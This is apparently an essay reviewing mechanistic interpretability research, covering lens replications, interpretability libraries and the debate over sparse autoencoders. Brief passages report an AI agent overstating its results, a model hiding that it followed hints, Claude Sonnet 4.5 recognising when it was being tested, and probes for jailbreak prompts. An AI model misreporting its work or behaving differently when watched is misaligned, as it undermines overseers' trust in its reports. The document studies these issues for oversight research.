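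The beginner's second measure is harder to dismiss because it should suit a method that averages over later tokens. It scored each lens on the tokens one to five places further ahead. The Jacobian lens scored eight to nine nats worse on GPT-2 Small, which would mean giving the right token thousands of times less probability. But upcoming tokens aren't necessarily the concepts a model is using, and the beginner tested only the tenth of 12 layers. The choice of layer may matter, because in Sonnet 4.5 the last few layers mostly represent the next token.

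The small number of texts is a less convincing explanation. The first fit used 30 texts, while the paper used about 1,000, but a second fit with 150 gave almost the same result. In Anthropic's tests, ten texts were enough to outperform the logit lens, and Nanda used 25.

The beginner's choice of tokens to average over mattered much more. Leaving out the first 32 tokens of each text improved the average rank in GPT-2 Small's early layers from 8,320 to 408. Gurnee and colleagues had found no meaningful gain from excluding early tokens on Sonnet 4.5, whereas Nanda's team skipped the first four on Qwen because those tokens had unusually large activations. A setting that makes no difference on the original model can therefore ruin a replication on another. Even with the early tokens left out, the logit lens still did far better on GPT-2.

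Model size may explain part of the result. *JLence* also measured next-token prediction, and in the middle layers of a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, the logit lens matched or beat the Jacobian lens. The Jacobian lens did better on a model with 7 billion parameters, where its top prediction at layer 19 matched the model's 10.7% of the time, compared with 2.7% for the logit lens. But the logit lens again does better on Sonnet 4.5, which is presumably much larger, so size can't be the whole explanation.

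The logit lens also works unusually well on GPT-2. According to *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026), it fails entirely on some other models, such as BLOOM and OPT. If GPT-2's middle layers already use nearly the same directions as its last layer, the Jacobian lens has little to correct and can add errors of its own.

The GPT-2 result is weak evidence against the paper's main claim, because it didn't test whether the lens finds unspoken concepts. It is stronger evidence that the Jacobian lens isn't a simple upgrade that anyone can apply to any model. A fairer test would use a small model that can answer two-step questions without writing out the steps. In *JLence*, for example, the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model had to complete a sentence about the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower is. The Jacobian lens ranked "Paris" near the top by layers 7 to 13, long before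 the logit lens did. This is only one prompt, but it comes much closer to testing the paper's main claim.

### Can the lens catch a model hiding something?

A method can replicate and still be of little practical use. One commenter on Nanda's review ran a preregistered test of whether Neuronpedia's lens for Qwen2.5-7B could detect when a model had silently followed a hint. The lens scored 0.746 on new data, while a baseline that only counted words scored 0.690. This lead was smaller than the margin the commenter had set beforehand, so the test did not establish that reading the activations was better than reading the transcript.

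Nanda had expected many false alarms. The commenter ran a control with no hidden behavior to find and described its score of 0.591 as chance. But the interval around that score was 0.532 to 0.659, which is entirely above 0.5. If guessing scores 0.5, as it does on the usual measure of this kind, the lens may have picked up a small false signal.

*A topic detector, not a lie detector*, a pilot study that used about $14 of computing, tested whether a DeepSeek model's activations contained words such as "Taiwan" when the model gave an answer that followed political guidelines. On proper nouns, the Jacobian lens distinguished these prompts from controls with a score of 0.97, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The logit lens scored 0.72. But an extra control, using prompts about China that had nothing to do with the guidelines, produced 89% of the same signal, so the Jacobian lens was mostly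 detecting the topic rather than lies.

### Five organizations repeat circuit tracing

Researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind carried out a more coordinated replication in August 2025 (Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, *The Circuit Analysis Research Landscape*). They tested attribution graphs, which Anthropic had first used to study Claude 3.5 Haiku. By then there were three separate implementations: the circuit-tracer library, EleutherAI's Attribute and an internal one at Goodfire.

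The method worked on open-weight models. In Gemma-2-2B's graph for the Dallas question, the researchers found both the step through "Texas" and shortcuts straight from Dallas to Austin. Michael Hanna and Aaron Mueller extended the method to new behavior, finding latents in Llama 3.2 1B that track where clauses end. Changing these latents altered how the model continued ambiguous fragments such as "Because the suspect changed the file". The small models' mechanisms were often less interesting than Haiku's. Nobody had yet reproduced a recent extension of the method to attention on an open-weight model.

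Some findings differed from earlier work. One team had found evidence that language models represent numbers along a helix and add them using trigonometry, but attribution graphs for addition show something like a lookup table, with latents for particular combinations of inputs. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that transcoders break up the helix because their training rewards preserving information but not its geometry.

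Goodfire found a similar disagreement when it studied how GPT-2 completes "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a number above 11. Hanna and others had described a circuit for this in 2023. Goodfire's transcoder latents also helped with the task, but many were active only for a narrow range of years, and one responded to whether the number was odd or even, which seems useless here. In *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism*, Goodfire suggests that the differences may come from how sparse models break up a computation. Both teams studied GPT-2, so a difference between models can't be the reason. Repeating a claim with another method on the same model is a useful fourth check, because it can reveal what each method contributes to the result.

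The study also tested transcoder designs. Skip transcoders have an extra linear connection, which in theory could provide much of the benefit of cross-layer transcoders with fewer computing resources. On GPT-2, skip transcoders reconstructed the MLP outputs more accurately but generally produced worse graphs, in which more of the influence came from unexplained errors. They had some advantage on Llama. Cross-layer transcoders beat single-layer ones even with the same number of parameters, which supports Anthropic's original choice.

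Four teams divided up the work on eleven kinds of transcoder, more than one team could easily have handled (Lin, 2025, *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity*). Anthropic also spent considerable time helping the others implement its method. That help makes failures from simple misunderstandings less likely, but it made the replication less independent, as did the involvement of Lindsey and Ameisen, who had both worked on the original research. The study still reported the problem with addition, which makes its positive results more believable.

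### A harness for repeating papers

*Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, April 2026) described internal representations of emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Outsiders couldn't rerun the study because, as *Reproducing Emotion Vector Part I* points out, the model was closed and Anthropic had released no code for the work. That project therefore rebuilt the method on Llama 3.1 8B.

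Zach Goldfine, who was learning interpretability from the ARENA exercises, wanted to make such work easier to repeat. His MechInterp-Replication is a framework that runs a paper's experiments on different models and reports the results in the same format. It can run on a MacBook. A user asks a coding agent to replicate a paper on a chosen model, then submits the results to the shared repository. Goldfine's first attempt was a draft replication of the emotion study on six Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 1 to 9 billion parameters.

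Testing a claim on six models gives a much better idea of how general it is than testing it on one, provided that the harness is correct. If the harness reads activations from the wrong token, for instance, all six results will be wrong in the same way. Lin and colleagues asked for comparisons with manual replications, and for the harness to produce code that others could rerun. Both would help distinguish a false claim from a bad replication.

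A partial replication by someone else used Llama 3.3 70B, a much larger model, and found mostly similar results, with one clear difference. At the start of the assistant's reply, Llama's emotion representations had a correlation of 0.63 with the user's emotion, compared with 0.11 in Sonnet 4.5. This could reflect a real difference in how the companies trained their models, so recording the replication only as a success or failure would leave out its most interesting result.

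### Checking the libraries against each other

All these experiments depend on the software reading the right numbers, but Lin's team found errors in other interpretability tools when it checked Neuronpedia's interp-engine against them. Lin doesn't name the tools or describe the errors in the announcement, so researchers can't tell from it whether an old result needs checking. The team did publish its comparison scripts, which anyone can rerun.

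Agreement between two libraries is stronger evidence if they don't share underlying code. TransformerLens now runs HuggingFace's code, so it would inherit many of HuggingFace's errors. interp-engine is a more independent check because it normally uses vLLM, a separate program for running models. Another interpretability library, which tests every model as it loads, caught a bug in version 4.54 of HuggingFace Transformers on the first day.

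It helps if volunteers record the versions of all the software they use. If a replication fails a year later, the next person can install the old versions and check whether the software caused the failure before questioning the claim.

### How often do results replicate?

No one seems to have estimated what share of published interpretability results replicate. We can't estimate it from the cases above, because people tend to repeat famous papers, and a beginner whose attempt fails may assume the mistake was their own and never publish the result.

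*The Story is Not the Science* (2026) comes closest to a systematic check, though it covers research by AI agents instead of the published literature. It describes a system that reruns an agent's experiments and compares the results with the agent's report. Many runs failed for ordinary reasons, such as missing packages or activations of the wrong shape. In a project on how models complete acronyms, the rerun found an overlapping circuit, but a correlation that the agent had reported as 0.66 came out as 0.72 in all three evaluations. In another project, on the task with two names, the agent wrote that its evidence "strongly supports" its conclusion, although the circuit's measured performance was −4.2%. Rerunning the code wouldn't have caught this second error, because the number was already in the agent's own results and had to be compared with the text.

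*Mechanist* (2026) gave AI systems only the claim from each of 16 recent papers on nine topics, and the systems had to design the experiments themselves. This tests the AI systems, so a failure doesn't necessarily count against the paper. The sample is also small. If 12 of 16 randomly chosen papers replicated, the true replication rate for the field could still be anywhere from about 50% to 90%.

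A useful estimate would need a larger random sample and a definition of success that the researchers fix in advance. The definition matters because one could reasonably count two or three successes in the six tests of the Jacobian lens in Qwen, and Nanda described the same results as a replication of the core claims.

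## How do shared libraries influence which models and questions are studied?

OpenAI released GPT-2 Small in 2019, and researchers were still testing new interpretability methods on it in October 2026. They often run these tests on the kind of two-name sentence that Redwood Research studied in 2022. TransformerLens and its tutorials made that experiment easy, so the software may be part of the reason. But the model also takes little compute to run, and reusing an old task lets researchers compare a new method with earlier ones.

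### Which models and tasks recur

There seems to be no count of the models studied in mechanistic interpretability papers alone, but three surveys of overlapping research give some idea. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) recorded the largest open-weight model in each of 184 interpretability papers. Much better open models were available by February 2023, but 60.6% of the papers published since then studied only models that scored below 40% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing earns 25%.

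*The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) reviewed 337 papers on the syntactic abilities of language models. Of the results in those papers, 30% were about Google's BERT and 58% were about BERT or one of its variants. *Modelpedia* (2026), a catalog of published findings about AI models, found that researchers most often analyzed the Llama, GPT and Mistral families.

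*CircuitKIT* (2026), which describes a toolkit for finding circuits, calls indirect object identification the most-replicated task in the circuit-discovery literature. In this task, a model must choose which of two names completes a sentence. At least seven papers from 2026 use it on GPT-2. Several also use the greater-than task, in which the model predicts the year a war ended, and *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) adds a task on three-letter acronyms.

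Seven papers are too few to show how common the task is across the field. In Belinkov, Mueller and colleagues (2025), *Proceedings of the 8th BlackboxNLP Workshop*, only four of the first 19 abstracts name a model. Two of those name Gemma 2, and none names GPT-2. This is a tiny sample, but it suggests that GPT-2 is more dominant in circuits research than in interpretability generally.

Even a standard task isn't quite the same in every paper. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports that GPT-2 Small gets 79.7% of its two-name prompts right, while *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) describes the model as nearly perfect. The second paper uses the logit difference, which compares the right name only with the wrong one. The first probably requires the right name to score higher than every other token.

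### How software can influence the choice

Researchers are more likely to study a model if their library supports it. In a 2022 problem about T5 XXL, a large Google model, Nanda warned of "major infrastructure pain" because TransformerLens didn't support it. Version 3.0 of TransformerLens added support for many kinds of model in April 2026 but dropped the setting for spreading a model over several GPUs, the processors that run large models. According to Larson, the maintainers were still working out a replacement. Researchers could therefore still have trouble using a supported model if it was too big for one GPU.

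Libraries also affect which parts of a model people examine. In *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024) argue that TransformerLens encourages work on layers, heads and neurons because it provides ready-made access to them. Some features don't correspond to any of these. For example, language models can represent the days of the week as seven directions arranged in a circle, within a plane that involves many neurons. TransformerLens users can still study the circle, because a hook function can do any calculation on the activations, but they first have to find the plane with other code. Mueller and colleagues don't count papers by library, so their argument is plausible, but they haven't measured the effect.

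Default settings determine which analyses work without extra effort. For example, calculating a head's direct effect on the logits takes an extra line of code now that TransformerLens leaves a model's weights unprocessed by default. Dumas (2025) describes a library, *nnterp*, that gives access to attention patterns only on request, because reading them requires a slower way of computing attention. Someone in a hurry may therefore look only at layer outputs. Nobody seems to have measured how often defaults like these change what people study.

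Sharing trained components can save even more work than sharing code. GPT-2 Small has an open sparse autoencoder for every layer, so a student can follow a latent through the whole model in an afternoon. Neuronpedia's sets for the Qwen 3.5 and Olmo 3 models cover only one layer, so a student would have to train more autoencoders before starting the same project. Attribution graphs also require transcoders trained for the model being studied. The circuit-tracer abstract in the proceedings edited by Belinkov and colleagues reports tests on models with up to 14 billion parameters.

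Tutorial examples can become standard tasks, and the names task is the clearest case. Nanda turned Redwood's experiment on this task into a tutorial for TransformerLens, and his 2022 list directed newcomers to it. In Kunvar's Coda table of that list, 11 problems extend the Redwood paper, and three more involve training small models on a version of the task. *CircuitKIT* now includes the task as a built-in dataset. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues used 32 prompts from the task to measure the speed of their own software.

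Small details of the prompts have also spread. *Certified Circuits* (2026) adds distracting phrases that mention a drink, a necklace and a basketball to its questions about wars. All three are on the list of objects that *All Circuits Lead to Rome* gives for the names task, where John might hand one of them to Mary.

### Software, computing costs or earlier papers?

The names task no longer depends on TransformerLens. *Certified Circuits*, for example, uses it with GPT-2 Small loaded directly from HuggingFace. Explanations in papers for choosing the task mostly refer to earlier research. *IBCircuit* (2026) uses both its tasks because other researchers had studied them, which makes the comparison fair. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* uses the names task partly for practical reasons, since the answer is a single token and the names, places and objects are easy to vary.

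BERT's popularity also suggests that a field can concentrate on one model without a shared library causing it. The number of papers in the syntax review peaked in 2022, and TransformerLens only appeared in August of that year. Graichen and colleagues think BERT became popular because it was available early, performed well and suited many questions.

Computing limits sometimes affect which models are studied. *CircuitKIT* compares six methods on GPT-2 Small partly because it is the only size at which all six fit comfortably in memory. But *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* ran its experiments on H100 GPUs, which have 80 gigabytes of memory each, while GPT-2 Small's 124 million parameters take up about half a gigabyte. It repeated the experiments with 30 random seeds, which would have taken much more compute on a large model. Still, it could have used a larger model with fewer seeds, so compute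 alone doesn't explain the choice of a small one.

Researchers also depend on what others have trained and released. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) points out that the available models reflect particular research and commercial interests, so they aren't a representative sample of possible models. To find out whether a circuit depends on a model's random starting point, a researcher needs several versions of the model that differ only in their starting point. Few developers release these, but the paper recommends EleutherAI's Pythia models as an exception.

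For the names task, earlier papers now seem to matter more than any library. The tutorial probably helped make the task popular, but researchers would have a good reason to keep using the task even if TransformerLens disappeared. The libraries probably have more influence on which parts of a model people examine, and on whether someone with little time tries an unfamiliar model.

Some researchers deliberately add less familiar models. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, includes GPT-2 Small because it is so well studied, but also a small Qwen model that few had studied. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) tests GPT-2 Small alongside a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters. Its results also give a good reason to vary the prompts, since a circuit found on an equal mix of two tasks worked for both, but a circuit found on either task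 alone did not. Researchers who all use one standard dataset may learn more about that dataset than about the model.

### What each design makes easy

The main libraries differ in how much they standardize and where the model runs:

| Tool | Design | Easy | Harder |
|---|---|---|---|
| TransformerLens | The same named hook points in every model | Comparing individual heads and neurons across models | Spreading one model over several GPUs, as of version 3.0 |
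| nnsight with NDIF | Direct access to each model's own parts, on the user's computer or a shared server | Changing any part of a very large model that the server hosts | Reusing code on a model whose parts have other names |
| nnterp | nnsight with common names for the main parts | Repeating a layer-by-layer experiment on many models | Reading single neurons, or what a head compares and copies |
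| pyvene | Interventions that the user describes in a configuration | Testing whether a group of directions carries a particular variable | Exploring without a hypothesis |
| interp-engine | A fast program for running models, with 34 standard hook points | Reading and steering large models while they write | Reaching calculations between those points |

nnsight separates the experiment from the computer that runs it. The user writes ordinary code inside a marked block, for example to set three neurons in Llama-3.1-8B to 10, which makes the model complete a sentence with "lie" instead of "truth". The library doesn't run this code immediately. It records the steps as a graph, which it can send to the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF). NDIF's server already has the model in memory, so it carries out the steps as the model runs and returns only the values that the user asked to save.

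Many people can share one copy of a model this way, because nobody's changes are permanent. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues found that running an experiment remotely was faster than running it on their own hardware for models with about 3 billion parameters or more. Users can choose only from the models that NDIF hosts, so the service also makes some models more convenient to study than others.

They also compared nnsight with three other libraries. On Llama-3.1-8B, all four took about a third of a second to patch the 32 prompts. But TransformerLens took 21 seconds to load the model, compared with 6 for nnsight, probably because it was converting the weights to its standard format. The test predates TransformerLens 3.0. A 15-second difference in loading time is unlikely to change anyone's research plans, so speed on a single machine is a poor explanation for the choice of model.

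nnsight's weakness is that every family of models names its parts differently. The list of layers is `transformer.h` in GPT-2 and `model.layers` in Llama, so code for one fails on the other. nnterp renames the main parts and keeps the original HuggingFace model, and it worked with more than 50 models when it came out. It suits a question such as whether the same layers matter in Llama and Gemma. It is less suitable for repeating Nanda's analysis of the names circuit, which patched where each head looks separately from what it copies. On the nnterp package page, Dumas lists access to those values as a feature still to be added. Until then, the user has to go back to nnsight and each model's own names.

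pyvene starts from a hypothesis. Suppose a researcher thinks that a model stores the day of the week in a few directions at layer 10. The library can help find the directions and swap their values between two prompts, to test whether the answer changes as predicted. Mueller and colleagues recommend methods like this for checking an idea, but the researcher has to think of the mechanism first. Sparse autoencoders don't require that.

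interp-engine, from August 2026, makes large models quicker to study. Neuronpedia had it write a response with the newly released DeepSeek V4 Flash while reading it with a Jacobian lens, and it finished about seven times sooner than HuggingFace's library. Lin notes that vLLM, the serving program it runs on, by itself gives access only to the residual stream, so his team had to add the other hook points.

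### A model with a trillion parameters

Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* shows how much work remains when no shared tool fits. The company wanted to train a sparse autoencoder on Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model with a trillion parameters. For a first attempt, it needed one layer's activations on 3 billion tokens, ten times as many as Bloom used for each autoencoder on GPT-2 Small. At 100 tokens per second, collecting the activations would have taken about a year.

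Goodfire's engineers modified SGLang, another program for serving large models. SGLang is fast because it breaks long texts into pieces and processes tokens from unrelated texts together, so the engineers had to track which activation belonged to which token. They also had to copy the activations out of the GPUs without stalling the model. Each group of eight GPUs then processed 14,000 tokens per second, and ten groups could finish in about six hours. A simpler method on the same hardware would have taken nearly a week. The compressed activations filled about 33 terabytes.

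Running 80 GPUs for six hours takes 480 GPU-hours, which would cost about $1,400 at $3 per GPU-hour. This excludes the cost of training the autoencoder, storing the data and all the failed attempts. A volunteer with a small grant would probably find it harder to do the engineering and get 80 GPUs at once than to pay for one successful run.

The engineering also affected what Goodfire could look at. Each of the eight GPUs holds only a slice of a layer, so reading values inside the layer would have meant collecting and joining partial results. The engineers instead read the residual stream just after the MLP, where the model had already combined those results. They say this gave them the most useful signal for the least work. Since vLLM also exposes only the residual stream by default, it is easier to study what a layer of a very large model passes on than which head or neuron produced it.

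### Do researchers follow the tools, or the tools follow the research?

There is a good case that shared tools mostly help. *CircuitKIT* uses the names task because researchers have described the task's circuit head by head, so they can check a new method against known heads as well as its own score. A familiar model is useful for this even if nobody is interested in the model itself.

Shared software also lets people fix an error once for everyone. For example, nnterp's tests caught a bug in HuggingFace 4.54 on the first day. The new version changed the output of Llama and Qwen layers from a tuple to a tensor, a plain array of numbers. Code that took the first item of the tuple to get the activations could now get only the activations for the first prompt in a batch, with no error message. Dumas reports that the change caused silent bugs in many experiments. Researchers maintaining their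 own code would have had trouble noticing it so quickly.

Researchers also build new tools when the old ones don't suit their question. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues wrote nnsight because large models were hard to study, and Goodfire modified SGLang for the same reason. But the first group was a large university team, and Goodfire is a company with infrastructure engineers. A beginner with two free weeks is much more likely to change the question to fit the software. How much the software determines the question may therefore depend on the researcher's resources.

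The release of TransformerLens 3.0 offers a way to test whether library support affects which models researchers study. If missing support was holding them back, papers on the newly supported models should have increased after April 2026, and by more than papers on already supported models of similar size and popularity. If the library instead adds models that researchers already study, most of the papers should have come before the release. Larson's account of growing requests shows that some people wanted support before it was added. Interviews with them could show whether they used another library, waited, or studied GPT-2 instead.

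NDIF could help measure how computing costs affect which models researchers study. If cost is the main obstacle to studying larger models, researchers who get free access through NDIF should move to them even when they keep the same software and questions.

It is hard to test whether a library affects which parts of a model people examine, because people choose libraries that suit their plans. A course could get around this by randomly assigning half its students to TransformerLens and half to pyvene, and giving everyone the same model and open question. If the first group mostly reported attention heads and the second mostly groups of directions, the difference would come from the tools.

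## Did work on sparse autoencoders repay the attention that open tools drew to it?

Hardly anyone used sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on language models before the fall of 2023, but by March 2025 Neuronpedia held over 60 million latents and other units. That month, one of the teams that had done most to improve SAEs announced that it was no longer prioritizing that work.

### How SAEs became the default

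Bricken and colleagues published *Towards Monosemanticity* on October 4, 2023. Announcing the paper, Anthropic wrote that for the first time, the next main obstacle to interpreting large language models was "engineering rather than science". If that was right, building larger and better SAEs was useful work, and many people began doing it. A reviewer later wrote in a comment on the forum post about the paper that SAEs had "significantly shaped the research of the field", including the reviewer's own.

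Bloom's SAEs for GPT-2 Small followed in February 2024, and the code behind them became SAELens. That spring, Google DeepMind's interpretability team said its two main goals were to scale SAEs to larger models and to study their basic science. Some of the same researchers designed a new type, the gated SAE. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues presented it in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* as a better trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction. Anthropic and OpenAI trained SAEs with millions of latents on their private models.

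In July 2024 Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a set of more than 400 SAEs for its Gemma 2 models. Neuronpedia hosted them, so a student could study a fairly modern model's latents without training anything.

The free tools made sparse autoencoders (SAEs) the easiest thing for an outsider to work on. They did not create the interest in SAEs, since three large companies were funding their own SAE work at the same time.

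### Tests against simpler methods

An SAE learns its latents without labeled examples, which is its main attraction. But a researcher who already knows what to look for can collect examples and use something simpler. One option is difference-in-means, which subtracts the average activation on texts without a concept from the average on texts with it:

$$v = \bar{x}_{\text{with}} - \bar{x}_{\text{without}}$$

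The dot product $v \cdot x$ then scores a new text for the concept, and adding $v$ to the activations steers the model toward that concept.

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared SAEs with such methods on two Gemma 2 models. Its concepts came from Neuronpedia's automatic labels for Gemma Scope latents, so each concept had a latent that supposedly matched it. The detection test used responses written by a language model, some of which included a given concept and some of which did not. Difference-in-means distinguished them with an average score of about 0.94, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, while the SAE latents scored about 0.70. The SAE score rose to about 0.92 when the researchers chose each latent using labeled examples instead of its Neuronpedia label, so much of the failure at detection came from the Neuronpedia labels.

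For steering, a language model rated each response from 0 to 2 on whether it included the concept ($c$), followed the instruction ($i$) and read fluently ($f$). The overall score is the harmonic mean

$$\frac{3}{1/c + 1/i + 1/f}$$

and is zero if any of the ratings is zero. A response full of references to the concept that ignores the user's question therefore gets nothing. Simply asking the model to include the concept averaged about 0.89, and the SAEs about 0.17. Difference-in-means managed only about 0.24, so the method that did best at detection was also poor at steering. Choosing latents with labeled examples didn't help the SAEs here.

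In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*, which included a test closer to a real safety problem. They tried to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including prompts with jailbreaks (tricks for getting around a model's safeguards). They trained classifiers on some jailbreaks and tested them on others. They had expected SAEs to do well on the new jailbreaks, because a classifier that uses a few meaningful latents should be less likely to learn accidental patterns in the training data.

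An ordinary linear probe was nearly perfect even on new jailbreaks. A classifier using a single SAE latent could not fit the training data. A classifier using about 20 latents fitted the training data and similar test prompts, but did distinctly worse than the linear probe on the new jailbreaks. Further training of the SAEs on chat data closed about half the gap.

Part of the problem was lost information. If $e$ is the difference between the activations $x$ and the SAE's reconstruction $\hat{x}$, a linear probe with weights $w$ computes

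$$w \cdot x = w \cdot \hat{x} + w \cdot e$$

and a probe that sees only the reconstruction loses the last term. An SAE can explain over 90% of the variance and still lose most of a concept, if that concept accounts for little of the variance. The team found that probes trained on reconstructions were indeed worse on new jailbreaks than probes trained on the original activations.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) looked beyond harmful intent and tested SAE probes on 113 datasets. They included conditions that should favor SAEs: few examples, unbalanced classes, wrong labels, and test data that differs from the training data. For each dataset, they used a validation set to choose the best classifier, first from ordinary methods alone and then from ordinary methods and SAE probes together. SAE probes sometimes performed best on individual datasets,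 but adding them to the options did not consistently improve the results.

This is strong evidence against using SAEs as detectors when labels exist, because an SAE only had to help some of the time to raise the combined score. The researchers had also hoped for a different result. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they write that promising SAE results repeatedly misled them at first, and that the advantage disappeared whenever they tried hard to find a strong baseline. An earlier post by the same researchers had been more positive.

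In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested how much training contributes to an SAE by building versions in which either the latents' directions or their activation patterns were partly random. On real activations, these came close to fully trained SAEs. For example, they scored 0.87 on the usual automatic test of how well latents can be labelled, while fully trained SAEs scored 0.90. On artificial data, three of the four standard SAE designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features while explaining about 71% of the variance.

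The random baselines seem a more serious problem than the Matryoshka SAEs' scores on SynthSAEBench. The baselines suggest that a readable latent is weak evidence that training found something the model uses. The SynthSAEBench scores count only the closest match for each latent, and even a perfect SAE in that test would have had enough latents for only a quarter of the features.

### Was detection the wrong test?

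Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) call *Steering LLMs?* a partial rebuttal of *AxBench*. When they selected and labeled latents with a supervised procedure, SAEs steered almost as well as LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by training a small number of extra weights. In *AxBench*, LoRA had averaged about 0.6, well above the SAEs' 0.17 but below prompting. When they used only the parts of the procedure based on interpretability, they found that latents had surprisingly strong effects matching their labels.

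So the dictionary contained better steering directions than the first test had found. This defends SAEs less fully than the paper's title suggests, because the best result needs supervision. Someone with labeled examples of a concept could train the LoRA directly, without an SAE.

Another defense is that SAEs are for finding concepts nobody has thought of. Kenny Peng and colleagues argued this in a 2025 position paper, while accepting that SAEs do poorly on known concepts. The argument is sensible, because researchers have to think of harmful intent before they can build a probe for it. With an SAE, they can discover that a model has learned something odd and then build a probe for it.

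There is some evidence that SAEs can help researchers make discoveries. Kantamneni and colleagues mention studies that used SAEs to find a bias in a classifier and to identify misaligned features in a model trained on people's preferences. They object that each study examines one example in detail and that the baselines vary in rigor. In their own attempts at discovery, SAEs at first seemed good at finding accidental patterns and poor-quality data, but simple methods without an SAE gave similar results.

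Discovery is harder to score than detection because there is no list of what a researcher should find. A partial solution is to train a model to misbehave, then ask investigators to work out what is wrong with it without telling them how it was trained. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used AI agents as the investigators. Agents that could read activations as text, using the natural language autoencoders described earlier, found the root cause more often than agents with other tools. They could succeed without the data that had caused the misbehavior, which investigators in earlier work had needed. Discovery may be the right use for unsupervised methods, but SAEs now compete with natural language autoencoders there too.

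### Google DeepMind's pragmatic turn

The harmful-intent test was only one reason Google DeepMind changed direction. The team had also tried SAEs on unlearning and on other difficult probing tasks without success. Problems such as absorption and missing features had accumulated, and the few successes seemed contrived or limited to discovery. A member of the team argued that if SAEs were as good as people hoped, finding uses for them shouldn't have been so hard.

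In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published on December 1, 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues described their team's larger shift away from reverse-engineering whole models. The team would choose problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI and measure progress on proxy tasks, which are measurable stand-ins for the real problem. For example, detecting harmful prompts that use unfamiliar jailbreaks is a proxy task for catching misuse. Reconstruction error is not a suitable measure because an SAE can reduce it without becoming more useful.

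Nanda's favorite example comes from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 for misaligned behavior, which he describes in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk given the day after the post. Anthropic noticed that the model often recognized when it was being tested, in which case good behavior proves little. Its interpretability team therefore steered the model's activations to suppress this awareness and checked whether the model behaved worse. The team needed a direction that suppressed the awareness, but didn't have to explain most of the mechanism behind it.

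Nanda and colleagues called on researchers in companies and universities to join them, including for work outside mechanistic interpretability. They think the field's skills transfer well to neglected problems elsewhere. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) estimates that pragmatic interpretability already had the equivalent of 30 to 60 people working on it full-time.

The call has mixed consequences for volunteers. Anyone with a laptop and some labeled text can train a linear probe on a small model, but Nanda's example requires the activations of a leading private model.

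Leo Gao of OpenAI objected within days, arguing in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* that full understanding was still the right goal and that researchers were making progress toward it, with simpler circuits that described models more faithfully. His team trained models with most of their weights set to zero, which makes their circuits much easier to read. Such models are small and take a lot of compute for what they can do, so the work is better evidence that a network can be understandable than that anyone can understand the networks in use.

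Judging methods by proxy tasks also favors those that work soonest. A method that needs five years of basic research will perform worse than a linear probe throughout those years. Nanda and colleagues leave room for open-ended exploration but recommend a time limit on it. That seems reasonable for a person choosing a project, but it could be a mistake if everyone in the field did it.

### The return to neurons

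SAE releases continued after the negative results. Google DeepMind itself released a second Gemma Scope, and Neuronpedia added SAEs for Qwen and Olmo models in May 2026. The June edition of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) calls SAEs a valuable tool and includes research by Anthropic fellows on a new type, turn-averaged SAEs. A lab can stop basic research on a method and still use it, but by then the reason for having SAEs at all was in question.

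Researchers had turned to SAEs because neurons seemed uninterpretable. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, January 2026) found that a model's MLP neurons were as sparse a set of features as an SAE's latents. Arora and Wu, who had also led the work on *AxBench*, and their colleagues traced circuits using the neurons directly. About a hundred neurons were enough to control whether a model made its verbs agree with their subjects. On questions about the capital of the state containing a given city, small groups of neurons handled the step from city to state, and changing these neurons changed the answer.

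This matters a lot to outsiders. Circuit tracing was the use of sparse dictionaries that probes could not replace, but somebody first had to train transcoders for each model. Neurons are already part of every open-weight model, so they need no extra training.

In an October 2026 essay, Cammarata argues more broadly that the field began by studying networks themselves, then retreated to extracting lists of hypothesized features with increasingly elaborate training objectives, usually ignoring the original network. He thinks the jobs of many neurons only seem unrelated, because a neuron's role branches out during training. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", grew to detect "diy", and ended up responding to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron's top examples could easily call it a random mixture.

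Estimates of neuron interpretability are much higher now than in 2023. Bricken and colleagues scored neurons in a one-layer model for interpretability, and the median score was 0 out of 14. A project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure, while his current estimate for Qwen3-32B is about 90%. The models, tools and definitions have changed too, so it isn't clear how much of the difference comes from the neurons.

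Tigges and colleagues had AI agents write descriptions of neurons in another Qwen model. Given only a description, a language model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This is fairly easy, because random text is usually unrelated to the neuron. In a harder test, the researchers switched neurons off and used the descriptions to simulate them. In the range of strong activations, the simulations repaired 73% of the damage that simulation could repair. But SAE latents also had good labels by 2024 and were still poor detectors.

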